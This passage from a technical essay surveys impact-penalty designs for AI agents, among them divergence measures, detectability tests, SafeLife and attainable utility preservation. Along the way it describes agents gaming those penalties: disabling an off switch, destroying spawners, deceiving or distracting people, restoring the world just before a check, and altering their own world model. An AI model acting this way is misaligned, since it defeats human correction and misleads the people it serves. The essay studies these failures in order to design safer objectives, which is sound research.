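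The formula has a more basic problem, which gets worse as variables are added. Suppose the variables are the state of the vase and whether the lights are on in each of twenty unrelated houses, with each light on half the time. There are about two million combinations, each with a tiny probability. Smashing the vase changes the probability of any one combination by at most $0.9 \times 2^{-20}$, or about 0.0000009, whereas the same act had a penalty of 0.9 when the vase was the only variable. An AI that raised a thousand independent fifty-fifty variables to 90% each would have a penalty of about $10^{-46}$. The maximum becomes large only when the AI makes one exact combination likely, so adding variables, which is supposed to strengthen the penalty, can weaken it.

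Adding up the differences avoids this. Half the sum of the differences over all combinations is 0.9 when the agent smashes the vase, no matter how many lights are listed, and adding variables can never lower it. The 2012 post used such a sum (or an integral), which seems better than the later maximum. In the comments, Armstrong argued for taking a maximum over *time*, so that an AI couldn't seize control and then restore everything before a final check. This is a good use of a maximum and doesn't cause the dilution.

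The sum has the opposite weakness. If the list is detailed enough to reveal whether the AI is running, the sum reaches its maximum for every policy. The version in Naiff and Goel's review averages the largest difference in any variable between two states, and it can fail in a similar way. If the two states come from separate runs, at least one of twenty lights will almost certainly differ, so even an idle agent gets nearly the maximum penalty.

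### Infinite divergences

Statisticians often measure the gap between two distributions with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Let $P$ be the distribution given $\neg X$ and $Q$ the distribution given $X$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}(P \| Q)$ is infinite if $P$ gives some chance to an outcome that $Q$ rules out. The outcome "signal blocked" has probability 1 under $P$ and 0 under $Q$, so the sum contains $1 \times \log(1/0)$. Armstrong and Levinstein conclude that the measure won't work here, since it is infinite whatever the AI does.

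Leaving the signal off the list of outcomes only partly helps. An agent that always guards the vase makes "broken" impossible, and an agent that always smashes it makes "whole" impossible, so the divergence in this direction is infinite for both. In the other direction, it is $\log(1/0.9)$, about 0.11, for guarding and $\log(1/0.1)$, about 2.3, for smashing, which at least ranks smashing as the larger impact.

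Armstrong and Levinstein suggest bounded Bregman divergences, a family that includes the sum of squared differences in probability, and leave open whether these would do the job. The squared version is always finite, but for complete worlds, where the two distributions don't overlap, it reduces to

$$\sum_w P(w \mid X)^2 + \sum_w P(w \mid \neg X)^2.$$

If each distribution is spread evenly over a million worlds, the total is 0.000002. If the AI forces a single world to happen, the total is about 1. So the measure depends on how much the AI narrows the future, not on how far that future is from what would otherwise have happened.

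That is close to another of their suggestions, which is to compare only the shapes of the two distributions (their variances and the number and height of their peaks) without matching up worlds. The idea is that a powerful AI would make the future unusually predictable. They acknowledge that an AI might produce a distribution with the right shape over the wrong worlds. For example, an agent that made the vase break on 90% of visits instead of 10% would leave the variance and the height of the highest peak unchanged.

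### Whether it helps to know the AI was on

Another penalty in the 2017 paper measures how useful it is to know $X$. If the AI has changed little, learning that it was switched on should tell people little about anything they care about. Let $\mathcal{U}$ be a large set of utility functions, each of which scores how good a world is by some standard, and let $\mathcal{F}$ be a large set of facts that are possible with or without the AI. The penalty is

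$$R = \max_{u' \in \mathcal{U},\; \mathcal{S} \subset \mathcal{F}} \left|\mathbb{E}(u' \mid \mathcal{S}, X) - \mathbb{E}(u' \mid \mathcal{S}, \neg X)\right|.$$

Armstrong and Levinstein would have the AI, or another AI, choose $\mathcal{U}$ so that it probably includes everything humans value. They exclude utility functions that depend directly on whether the AI was on. The functions also need a common scale, because multiplying one by a thousand would otherwise multiply its difference by a thousand.

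A comparison of probabilities can detect the swap if the facts $\mathcal{S}$ include the visitor's stumble at the table. Let $u'$ be 1 if the vase ends up whole and 0 if it ends up broken. With no facts given, the swap policy scores 0, because it leaves the breakage rate at 10%. Given the stumble, the vase ends up whole with the swapping agent and broken without it, so the difference is 1.

But taking the maximum makes the test very crude. Guarding the vase also makes a difference of 1 if a visitor stumbles, as does smashing it if no one stumbles. Doing nothing scores 0 and every other policy scores 1, even if visitors stumble only once in a million visits. Averaging over the facts, as in the earlier comparison that took account of what the agent foresees, would give 0.1 for guarding, 0.9 for smashing and 0.2 for the swap.

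In 2012 Armstrong also considered requiring that $X$, the information about the AI, be less important than other pieces of information, but he couldn't find a good measure of importance. The name of the next US president seems more important than the name of a plant in his garden, but to someone who wants to track every particle, both are just information. He was more hopeful about checking whether the AI changes the *relative* importance of facts. If an AI were about to take over, the election would matter less than usual, and an obscure way of hacking the human mind with lights and sounds would matter much more.

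### Leaving no trace

Armstrong and Levinstein's detectability test starts from someone who may have lived in nineteenth-century London and left no record. If nobody today can tell whether this person existed, their impact was probably very low. (On the world as it is now, at least. A life can contain a lot of suffering and leave no record.)

For an AI, the evidence is everything in the world at some later time, perhaps 50 years on. *Reduced impact AI*, a post from 2013, proposed dividing the probability of this evidence if the AI existed by its probability if the AI never did. A ratio near 1 means the evidence is little help in telling whether the AI existed. In the paper, the AI estimates the conclusions of an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power, who might detect even the most careful AI from a complete record. The test therefore gives the reasoner a random fraction $\rho$ of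 the record and measures how large $\rho$ must be before the expected ratio, or its inverse, exceeds 10. The paper describes this threshold as somewhat arbitrary.

Suppose the record consists of a hundred vases in separate rooms, each with its own visitor and the usual 10% chance of breaking. If the AI smashes them all, each broken vase the reasoner looks at multiplies the ratio by $1/0.1 = 10$, so two are enough and $\rho = 0.02$. If the AI only raises the breakage rate to 20%, the expected ratio for each vase is

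$$0.2 \times \frac{0.2}{0.1} + 0.8 \times \frac{0.8}{0.9} \approx 1.11.$$

It takes 22 vases for the ratio to exceed 10, so $\rho = 0.22$. If the AI doesn't change the odds, the ratio stays at 1 regardless of the amount of evidence.

The paper gives this fraction as the penalty $R$, but the sign is wrong, because subtracting $R$ from the reward would penalize a subtle AI more than a destructive one. A designer would have to use something like $1-\rho$, which is 0 if the AI is never detected.

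An AI might also cause major disruption for decades and clean it up just before the check. Commenters on *Reduced impact AI* suggested checking at both 50 and 60 years, or throughout the period between them.

### Letting a wanted effect through

Any useful result makes the worlds with the AI differ from those without it, so a strict penalty would rule out useful results. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this by conditioning on the result as well. Suppose the AI's only intended output is a message $O$, and a device sends a random message if the AI is off, so that $O$ is possible either way. The penalty then compares $P(V_w \mid X, O)$ with $P(V_w \mid \neg X, O)$. The message's own effects cancel, but any effects the AI has by other routes are still penalized. The penalty therefore doesn't restrict the message, which could itself be dangerous.

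A variant also limits the message to some extent. The AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, or, if it is off, a random selector picks one. People later announce whether the chosen stock beat all the others, which a random pick does one time in a thousand. The AI can raise the odds of success without penalty, but it is penalized if the world after its announced success looks different from the world after a lucky random pick.

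### If another AI would have done the same

All these penalties rely on the $\neg X$ worlds to show what happens without the AI's plans. Those worlds may not show this because, as Armstrong and Levinstein note, people will probably try again if the signal fails.

Suppose that when the robot fails to start, its owner has a 99% chance of starting an identical one before the visitor arrives. If robots of this design smash the vase, the vase breaks with probability 1 given $X$ and $0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.991$ given $\neg X$. The damage is the same as before, but the penalty for smashing the vase falls from 0.9 to 0.009.

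Arbital's *Low impact*, an article in an online AI alignment reference, calls this the problem of the backup AGI (an AI with general abilities at roughly human level or above) and credits Armstrong with noticing it. Two AGIs share a task, and each would do all of it if the other did nothing. Each can conclude that its own actions make almost no difference, even though together they transform the world. An AGI might even build its own backup during one task and benefit from it in the next. A baseline that goes back to the original switch would count building the backup as impact, but Arbital points out that an AGI that minimizes impact across tasks may also try to influence which tasks its programmers give it.

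Waiting before trying again doesn't solve the problem. If the owner promises to wait three months, robots of the same design could favour changes that take effect in the fourth month. Using a different system as the fallback replaces this problem with another. If the fallback is safe, the designers could perhaps have used it from the start, and if it causes a disaster, that disaster becomes part of the baseline.

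Armstrong and Levinstein suggest adapting a method from the post *Acausal trade barriers*. In its example, one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each can make either one of the item it wants or ten of the item the other wants. They can't communicate, but they reason identically, so each expects the other to choose as it does. Both therefore make ten for the other. To prevent this, the designer subtracts from the paperclip AI's utility the amount it would expect if it had never been switched on. The staple AI would have made ten paperclips anyway, so cooperating is now worth $10 - 10 = 0$. Making its own paperclip is worth $1 - 0 = 1$, so the paperclip AI stops cooperating.

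The post doesn't apply this subtraction to impact penalties, but it works well in the room with the vase. Suppose the robot earns 50 points for its task if it goes straight through the vase and 48 if it walks round it. Without the subtraction, the replacement shrinks the penalty to $0.009\lambda$, and the robot smashes the vase unless the weight $\lambda$ is above about 222. With the subtraction, the task is worth only 0.5 or 0.48 points, because a replacement would have earned 99% of the points anyway. The reward has then shrunk by the same factor as the penalty, so the robot walks round the vase at any weight above about 2.2, the same threshold as with no replacement.

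This calculation assumes that the robot expects its replacement to copy whatever it decides. If the robot instead takes the replacement's behaviour as given, the subtracted amount is a constant and doesn't affect its choice. If it expects a careful replacement, smashing the vase has a penalty of 0.9 and walking round has none. If it expects a destructive one, smashing has a penalty of 0.009 and walking round has a penalty of $0.991 - 0.1 = 0.891$. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, so generations of robots could smash vases to have a low impact. The reply therefore works for only one of these two ways of reasoning about copies, and commenters on the post already wondered how it relates to ordinary causal reasoning.

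A simpler remedy is to make each AI ignore the others. If $Y$ is the event that the replacement is switched on, the penalty compares the probabilities given $X$ and $\neg Y$ with those given $\neg X$ and $\neg Y$, and the penalty for smashing the vase is 0.9 again. Armstrong and Levinstein call this a patch, since it covers only the AIs that somebody thought to list. They also show how to exploit it. One AI calculates the horizontal aim of a laser meant to deflect an asteroid, and another calculates the vertical aim. Each assumes the other is off, in which case the laser would miss and little would change, so each supplies its coordinate and the laser hits. A designer could use this to get a large benefit from two cautious AIs, but it also shows that AIs that ignore each other can have a large combined effect.

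The probabilities used to compute the penalty come from the AI's own model of the world, and Naiff and Goel worry that the AI could lower the penalty by changing this model instead of its behaviour. A benchmark avoids this problem because the tester makes the comparison.

### SafeLife's score

A commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* proposed testing the idea in Conway's Game of Life. An AI would control a 5-by-5 patch of squares, and the tester would run the game with and without the AI and count the squares that differ. Someone replied that this might be too chaotic to be much use. Wainwright and Eckersley built something similar in 2019 with SafeLife, but compared distributions instead of single boards.

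In the Game of Life, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives only if two or three are. The SafeLife agent walks around the board, adding and removing live cells. It earns 3 points for each live cell it creates on a blue goal square, 1 point for each red cell it removes, and 1 point for reaching the exit. Green cells form patterns that earn no points and are easy to destroy. Random spawners produce yellow cells, and a single spawner makes the whole level stochastic.

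The score for side effects takes four steps:

1. Run the level with the agent until it finishes, at time $t$. Run a copy of the starting board for $t$ steps without the agent.
2. Let both boards continue, and record the next 1,000 states of each.
3. For every square and every type of cell, work out the fraction of the 1,000 states in which the square contains that type. This is the cell's density there.
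4. For each type, compute the earth-mover distance between the two maps of densities, which is the least work needed to turn one map into the other by moving density from square to square.

Moving one unit of density by $k$ squares, counted horizontally and vertically, adds $\tanh(k/5)$ to the measured side effect. This is about 0.20 for one square, 0.76 for five and 0.96 for ten, and it never exceeds 1. Creating or removing a unit adds 1. Shifting a pattern slightly is therefore a small side effect, and destroying it counts about as much as moving it across the board.

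Averaging over 1,000 states also makes the comparison less sensitive to timing. A "blinker" is a row of three live cells that flips between horizontal and vertical at every step. If the agent delays it by one step, the individual boards differ in four squares at every step, but the densities are the same.

The method takes all 1,000 states from one continuous run, so it assumes that a single run visits each possible state about as often as many separate runs would. Wainwright and Eckersley think this assumption is safe in SafeLife, where patterns either settle down or keep regrowing quickly. It would fail in the room with the vase. A broken vase stays broken, so the vase would be either broken in all 1,000 states after a visit or intact in all of them. An agent that did nothing would score 0 if the two visitors happened to behave alike and 1 if they didn't, for an average of 0.18.

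In SafeLife itself, cutting the sampling noise on levels with spawners from about 10% to 1% would take about 100,000 states.

### A penalty that made things worse

Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They used the score above only for testing, because an agent trained on it might learn to pass the test without becoming safer in general. During training they used a much simpler penalty, which subtracted $\lambda$ points whenever a cell left its starting state and returned them if the agent restored the cell. They expected this penalty to do badly on boards that change by themselves.

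The table gives the results on levels with spawners, averaged over 100 levels played ten times each. Performance and side effects are fractions of the highest possible value, and episodes end after about 1,000 steps if the agent hasn't left.

| Task | Weight $\lambda$ | Performance | Steps | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns | 0 | 0.48 | 867 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
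| Create patterns | 0.5 | 0.39 | 999 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Create patterns | 1.0 | 0.29 | 996 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Create patterns | 1.5 | 0.03 | 1,001 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Remove patterns | 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Remove patterns | 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Remove patterns | 1.0 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Remove patterns | 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Without a penalty, yellow side effects were 0.09, no more than the noise. These agents destroyed some green patterns but had no lasting effect on the yellow ones, which grow back. On the removal task, a penalty weight of 0.5 raised the yellow score to 0.91. The spawners kept producing cells that weren't there at the start, and each one added to the penalty, so the agent had a reason to destroy the spawners. Wainwright and Eckersley report that such an agent would rather destroy a spawner than let it create new patterns. This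 is the same interference that the starting-state baseline produced with the sushi dish.

The agent with no penalty finished in 131 steps on average, while the agent with a penalty weight of 0.5 removed nearly as many red cells but stayed for 988. The second agent appears to have stayed longer because the spawners in a new level would have brought a burst of new penalties, which, as Wainwright and Eckersley explain, discourages agents from moving on.

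Their paper states generally that the penalty made agents less safe around the yellow patterns, but this is clear for only three of the six penalized agents in the table. The agents that created patterns left the yellow cells alone at weights of 0.5 and 1.0. The agent that removed patterns also left them alone at a weight of 1.5, but it hardly did anything at all. Green side effects on the removal task fell from 0.28 to 0.01 as the weight rose, so the green column alone would suggest that the penalty was working.

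On levels without spawners, the penalty reduced side effects but also lowered performance. For agents removing patterns, a weight of 1.0 lowered the green score from 0.27 to 0.19 and performance from 0.76 to 0.70. On a third set of levels, the agent only had to reach the exit, past both regular oscillating patterns and random ones. There, a weight of 0.1 cut the share of levels completed from 64% to 6.7% and did not protect the green patterns.

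### What the densities leave out

SafeLife's score depends only on how often each square is occupied, not on which squares are occupied at the same time. Two squares that are each occupied half the time might always be occupied together, or never. Both densities are one half in either case, so an agent that turned one situation into the other would score 0. In a blinker, for example, the squares to the left and right of the centre are always occupied together, while the left square and the one above the centre never are.

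The same gap can matter to people. Suppose a house has two vases, and each breaks on 10% of visits. If the breakages are independent, both vases break on 1% of visits. If the agent puts them on the same wobbly table and they always fall together, both break on 10% of visits. The average number of broken vases is the same in both cases, but with the shared table the owner is ten times as likely to have no vase left for flowers.

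Coarse-graining on combinations of variables would detect this, because "both broken" is a combination with its own probability. But it is impractical on a SafeLife board. The benchmark boards have 26 by 26 squares, so even if each square could only be alive or dead, there would be about $10^{203}$ possible boards. On a board with enough random activity, a thousand samples would hardly ever contain the same state twice, so two sets of samples taken without any agent would look completely different. A tester could instead compare how often each pair of squares is alive together, for all 228,150 pairs on the board. That would distinguish "always together" from "never together", but it would still miss any pattern that appears only when three squares are considered together.

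## Comparing expected values

A designer who can't list every possible board can still estimate how well an agent will do at a task from its current state. This estimate takes one number for each action, which the agent can learn by trial and error. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, penalizes an agent for changing these numbers across a set of auxiliary tasks it doesn't need to carry out.

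Turner and colleagues treat reward design as iterative. The designer writes a reward, sees what goes wrong and corrects it, but the correction comes too late if a factory robot has already wrecked the equipment. Nobody knows the correct reward in advance, but damage that makes that reward harder to earn usually makes many others harder to earn too. For example, a broken vase interferes with every goal involving vases. An agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals will therefore probably stay able to pursue the correct one.

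### The penalty and its scale

The designer supplies auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the best expected return for $R_i$, which is the average discounted reward the agent would collect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then did its best to earn $R_i$. The penalty adds up the changes relative to doing nothing:

$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|.$$

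The agent's full reward is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{PENALTY}(s,a)}{\text{SCALE}(s)}, \qquad \text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i(s,\varnothing).$$

Suppose the agent in the room with the vase has time for one action before the visitor comes in. The only auxiliary goal is to put flowers in the vase after the visit, which is worth 1 if the vase is whole and 0 if it isn't. Ignoring discounting, the goal is worth 0.9 if the agent does nothing, 1 if it locks the vase in a cupboard and 0 if it smashes the vase. The penalty is the absolute difference from doing nothing, divided by the scale of 0.9, so it is about 0.11 for locking the vase away and 1 for smashing it.

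The scaling term makes the units of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant. Multiplying a reward by ten multiplies all its Q-values by ten, and the division cancels this, but it doesn't cancel an added constant. If the flower goal also gave 10 points whatever happened, doing nothing would be worth 10.9, and the penalty for smashing would fall from 1 to about 0.08. Turner and colleagues also suggest scaling by the penalty of some mild action. This avoids the problem because that penalty is a difference between Q-values, so the constant cancels. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an earlier forum post that set out the method, uses as its mild action a device that makes a single paperclip. It also penalizes anything the agent expects to increase the paperclip's impact, since the agent could otherwise enlarge its own allowance.

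In the first version, $\lambda = 1$ is a useful reference point for the weight. If reaching the goal ends the episode, the agent can't earn any auxiliary reward afterwards, so the penalty equals the scale. With a task reward of 1, finishing is worth $1-\lambda$, so an agent with a weight above 1 never finishes.

The measure penalizes gains as well as losses, mainly so that people can still correct the agent. Suppose the owner is about to toss a coin to decide whether to switch the agent off, and an auxiliary goal is worth 1 if the agent stays on and 0 if it doesn't. If the agent does nothing, the expected value is 0.5. Disabling the switch raises this to 1, and shutting down lowers it to 0, so each action has a penalty of 0.5 before scaling. A measure that counted only losses would not penalize the agent for disabling the switch.

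### Why the designer doesn't have to choose a seed

The Q-values satisfy

$$Q_i(s,a) = R_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a').$$

The sum weights each possible next state by its probability, so it averages over chance before the subtraction. The designer doesn't need to match stumbles in one future to stumbles in the other, or to build a causal model of the visitor.

The penalty for doing nothing is always 0, because the formula subtracts $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ from itself. Without a task reward, every other action earns 0 or less, so an agent can't do better than to do nothing. This holds in any decision process, deterministic or stochastic. It also holds for each random seed, because a seed affects which states the agent visits but can't make a penalty negative. The future-task reward gave this guarantee only when chance events were shared. But the penalty's guarantee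 comes from the stepwise baseline, so the agent still has no reason to close a door it has left open.

The method can also detect the swap, which scored 0 earlier when the comparison averaged over all visits. To do so, it needs a state that records whether the visitor is about to stumble. If the visitor is about to stumble, saving the vase raises the value of the flower goal to 1, compared with 0 for doing nothing. If the visitor is steady, smashing the vase lowers the value from 1 to 0. The agent does each on 10% of visits, so the average penalty before scaling is 0.2. The two effects don't cancel because the formula takes the absolute value separately in each state.

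An agent can learn the Q-values without knowing the probabilities. After each move, it adjusts its estimate towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the state it reached:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\left(R_i(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a') - Q_i(s,a)\right).$$

Turner and colleagues prove that the estimates, the penalty and the resulting policy values all converge if the learning rate $\alpha$ shrinks suitably over time. In their experiments they set $\alpha$ to 1, so each new sample replaced the old estimate entirely. This does no harm on deterministic boards, but in the room with the vase the estimates would no longer approximate expected values. The estimated value of the flower goal would be 1 after a lucky visit and 0 after an unlucky one. Crossing the room without affecting the visitor would then have an average penalty of 0.18 before scaling, the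 same as in the separate-run comparison.

### Averaging the rollouts

Because $Q_i$ assumes that the agent then pursues the auxiliary goal, a one-step comparison can miss delayed effects. If the visitor is two steps away, an agent that does nothing now can still lock up the vase on the next step. The flower goal is worth 1 either way, so locking the vase up now has no penalty.

In an example from Turner and colleagues, an agent shuts down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and the auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on. They give a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch immediately. By their definitions the penalty should be 0, since an agent that waits one step before disabling the switch also stays on throughout. Comparing with an actual shutdown would give a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at their discount factor of 0.996.

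Inaction rollouts correct this, and they extend easily to stochastic worlds. The deterministic recursion used the single state that follows inaction. Here one averages over all the states that might follow:

$$RV(s) = (1-\gamma)V(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,\varnothing)\, RV(s').$$

Suppose an agent moves a vase from a firm shelf to a wobbly one, where it has a 10% chance of falling at each step. A whole vase is worth 1, a broken one is worth 0, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The rollout value is 1 on the firm shelf. On the wobbly shelf, the rollout value satisfies $RV = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times RV$, which gives about 0.53, so the penalty is about 0.47. Turner and colleagues instead compare the rollouts at a single later step. At step 9, the vase on the wobbly shelf is whole with probability $0.9^9 \approx 0.39$, so their penalty would be about 0.61.

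The designer has to average the rollouts for each shelf before subtracting. Moving a vase between two equally wobbly shelves should have no penalty, and it has none when the averages are compared. If the designer instead ran one rollout from each shelf and compared the vases at step 9, the vases would be in different states with probability $2 \times 0.39 \times 0.61$, or about 0.47. A harmless move would then look almost as bad as taking the vase off the firm shelf.

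Lindner and colleagues object to the assumption that the agent does nothing after the action it is considering. An agent that jumps can't plan its landing in such a rollout, so the penalty may include a fall that would never happen. They suggest that the agent follow its current policy in the rollout instead. That seems more realistic, but the penalty would then depend on a policy that changes in response to the penalty.

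Turner and colleagues tested the rollouts on five deterministic gridworlds, with 30 auxiliary rewards that assigned a random number to every state. The full method got the best outcome on all five. Without rollouts, the agent disabled its off switch unless $\lambda$ was above 1. Counting only losses also led it to disable the switch, and using inaction since the start as the baseline led it to put a rescued vase back on the belt. On a board where the agent could wedge a crate into a corner, five random rewards were enough to prevent this, although none was designed to protect the crate.

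### What the average hides

Suppose that doing nothing leaves a goal worth 1, and that some action leaves it worth 0 or 2 with equal chance. The average after the action is $0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1$, so the penalty is $|1-1| = 0$. But both possible outcomes differ from 1 by 1, so the average deviation is 1. The agent can therefore take such risks with the goal any number of times without a penalty.

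The version of attainable utility that Krakovna and colleagues tested alongside relative reachability would penalize the gamble, because it compares the values of two states instead of two actions. This distinction matters little in a deterministic environment. In a stochastic one, the measure takes the difference in value after the random outcome is known, so the average penalty here is 1. But if doing nothing also had a random outcome, the designer would again have to decide whether the same chance events apply to both states.

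A varied set of auxiliary rewards can also detect the gamble. Suppose the three outcomes are separate final states, and the designer gives each a random reward between 0 and 1. The average of two random numbers rarely equals a third, so the gamble has an expected penalty of $7/24$, or about 0.29. An action that was certain to replace one outcome with another would have an expected penalty of $1/3$. If the designer considered every possible reward between 0 and 1 and took the largest difference, the result would be the same as comparing the distributions directly. The gamble therefore goes undetected only if the auxiliary rewards are few or closely related, as they are likely to be in a large environment where each one takes a lot of training to learn.

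Averages also cause trouble when the agent makes a new plan after every step. *Towards a New Impact Measure* describes a button whose penalty is large enough that no plan would include pressing it more than five times. If each press by chance fails to bring the expected benefit, the agent replans and presses again, possibly indefinitely. The post proposes including past penalties in the score of any plan that involves acting.

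### Expected or realized utility

In *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, TurnTrout (Alexander Turner, 2019) argues that people judge how much an event matters by how it changes their ability to get what they want. In the comments, johnswentworth asked whether an AI should then preserve the utility people *expect* to attain or the utility itself. A person's utility function depends on variables in their picture of the world, and some of these may correspond to nothing real. For example, someone who believes in ghosts may want the ghosts to be happy.

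Both answers have problems. An AI could preserve expected utility by deception, since it would only have to keep the person believing that they could make the ghosts happy. To preserve actual utility, it would need to know what counts as making a ghost happy. Turner added a worse case for the first answer, in which a driver is about to realize that the car is heading for a cliff. That realization would lower the driver's expected utility, so the AI has a reason to distract them. He accepted that these formulas aren't good enough for an explicit objective, and said that attainable utility preservation tries to avoid the difficulty by penalizing behaviour that takes away people's power.

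In the ghost example, the expectation is wrong because the person's beliefs are wrong, whereas in the gamble the penalty misses the risk even though the probabilities are correct. A method that uses the agent's own Q-values doesn't give the agent a direct reason to deceive people, but it relies on the agent's model being accurate.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives a reason to accept averages. It describes avoiding side effects as a game in which the human tells the agent its objective only after some time, and the agent maximizes its expected performance over the plausible objectives. For such an agent, a goal worth 0 or 2 with equal chance is as good as a goal worth 1. If people would hate to lose the goal and care little about doubling it, the better outcome should be scored lower than 2. A score of 1.2, for example, gives an average of 0.6 and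 a penalty of 0.4 relative to the goal worth 1. This reasoning is sound for utilities that somebody has thought about, but random auxiliary rewards don't reflect anyone's attitude to risk.

A designer could instead make the penalty sensitive to risk. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* subtracts a penalty equal to a weight $\beta$ times the harm rate, the chance that an action turns out worse than a reference action. The gamble does worse than inaction half the time, so its penalty would be $\beta/2$. The penalty would be the same if the bad outcome were −100 instead of 0, because the harm rate doesn't measure the size of the harm. When inaction is also random, the harm rate again depends on how the outcomes of inaction are paired with those of the action.

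Standard deviations avoid the need for pairing, but the penalty depends on how one uses them. One option is to value each action at its mean minus $\kappa$ times its standard deviation, and then compare that value with the value of inaction. In the room with the vase, doing nothing has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3, while smashing the vase has 0 for both. The penalty for smashing is therefore $|0.9 - 0.3\kappa|$, which falls to 0 at $\kappa = 3$ because the lower standard deviation offsets the lower mean. Adding the absolute change in standard deviation as a separate term, weighted by $\kappa$, instead gives penalties of $0.9 + 0.3\kappa$ for smashing, $\kappa$ for the gamble and 0 for doing nothing.

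### False penalties from noisy estimates

In practice the agent has only estimates of its Q-values, and errors in them create penalties where there is no impact. Suppose an action and inaction are truly worth the same, and the agent estimates each value with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation $s$. The difference between the estimates has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 is its standard deviation times $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the expected false penalty is

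$$\sqrt{2}\,s \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = \frac{2s}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,s.$$

Doing nothing has no false penalty, because the agent subtracts an estimate from an identical one. Estimation errors therefore discourage acting, whereas the variation between separate runs discouraged doing nothing. If every estimate is off by about 1%, each harmless step has a scaled penalty of about 0.011. At Turner and colleagues' default weight of 0.67, a 20-step walk would lose about 0.15 from a task reward of 1.

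Adding auxiliary goals doesn't reduce the expected false penalty, because absolute values can't cancel each other out. More experience reduces it, but slowly. An agent that estimates the flower goal from 100 visits with each action has $s = 0.3/\sqrt{100} = 0.03$ and an expected false penalty of about 0.034, and it needs four times as many visits to halve this. Estimation errors would hardly change the real penalty of 0.9 for smashing the vase, so they mainly affect harmless actions.

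Errors that the two estimates share cancel. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the expected false penalty falls from $1.13s$ to about $0.36s$. A single neural network that estimates both values from the same picture may well make some of the same errors in both. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) suggests training a network to estimate the difference from inaction directly, but leaves this to future work.

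### SafeLife with and without spawners

In 2019 Wainwright and Eckersley wrote that attainable utility preservation needed more research before it could be applied to large environments that change by themselves. Turner and colleagues tried it in SafeLife the following year. They used a single auxiliary reward produced by a neural network, because a random reward for each of billions of states would be impossible to learn.

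The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and tries to reconstruct it, to summarize each board in one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent learned the Q-values for this reward over the next million steps. For the last 3.9 million steps, it trained on the task with the penalty, whose weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The researchers dropped the scaling term. They also averaged over the auxiliary rewards instead of summing them, which made no difference because there was only one.

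They compared this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty, and with another that lost points whenever the board differed from its starting state. Each agent trained on a set of eight boards and was tested on those same boards. Most tasks had four such sets, usually with five random seeds each. The side-effect score counted only disturbances to green cells. The table gives the results for attainable utility preservation as a share of those for the agent without a penalty.

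| Task | Random spawners | Green side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, easy | No | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove patterns, easy | No | About 75% | Similar |
| Create patterns, more green cells | No | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns | Yes | 39% | 111% |

The simpler penalty for changing the board also worked well on the three static tasks, where only the agent changes anything. It protected green cells much better than attainable utility did on the removal task and somewhat better on the board with more green cells, but the agent earned less reward with it on all three tasks.

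The two methods performed differently on the board with spawners. The agent with the simpler penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward, as one would expect when every new yellow cell adds to its penalty. The attainable-utility agent compared acting with doing nothing from the current board, so cells that had already appeared were included on both sides of the comparison. It also finished its episodes in 67% of the time. All the agents had trained on the easy static boards for two million steps before the spawners were introduced.

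This is the best evidence that an expected-value penalty can work in a stochastic environment. But the score is based on green cells, so it doesn't measure the most relevant kind of failure, destroying spawners, which a penalized agent did in Wainwright and Eckersley's experiments. There is some reason to think the attainable-utility agent didn't destroy them, because doing nothing has no penalty, but that argument applies only to an agent without a task.

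The size of the benefit also varied. In a separate set of runs on the easy static task, the same settings left just over half the side effects of the unpenalized agent, instead of 27.8%, and Turner and colleagues report that the results seem sensitive to which boards the agent trains on. They also tried an auxiliary reward that was a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken picture of the board. It did little on the static tasks but removed 48% of the side effects with spawners, while matching the main method's reward. (One sentence in the paper says that this version did extremely poorly there, which contradicts both that result and the paper's discussion.)

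On the easy static task, the agent did well with one auxiliary reward but not with four or eight. This is the opposite of the result in the gridworlds, and the researchers could not explain it. The false-penalty calculation doesn't explain it either, since averaging over more rewards leaves the expected false penalty unchanged. At a final weight of 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

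### Recent uses and criticisms

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list three limitations of the original method. It needs the best possible Q-values for every auxiliary reward, gives no principled way to choose $\lambda$, and doesn't guarantee any limit on how often harm occurs. They keep the sum of absolute differences but replace the Q-values with scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller language models. The weight then changes after each action according to

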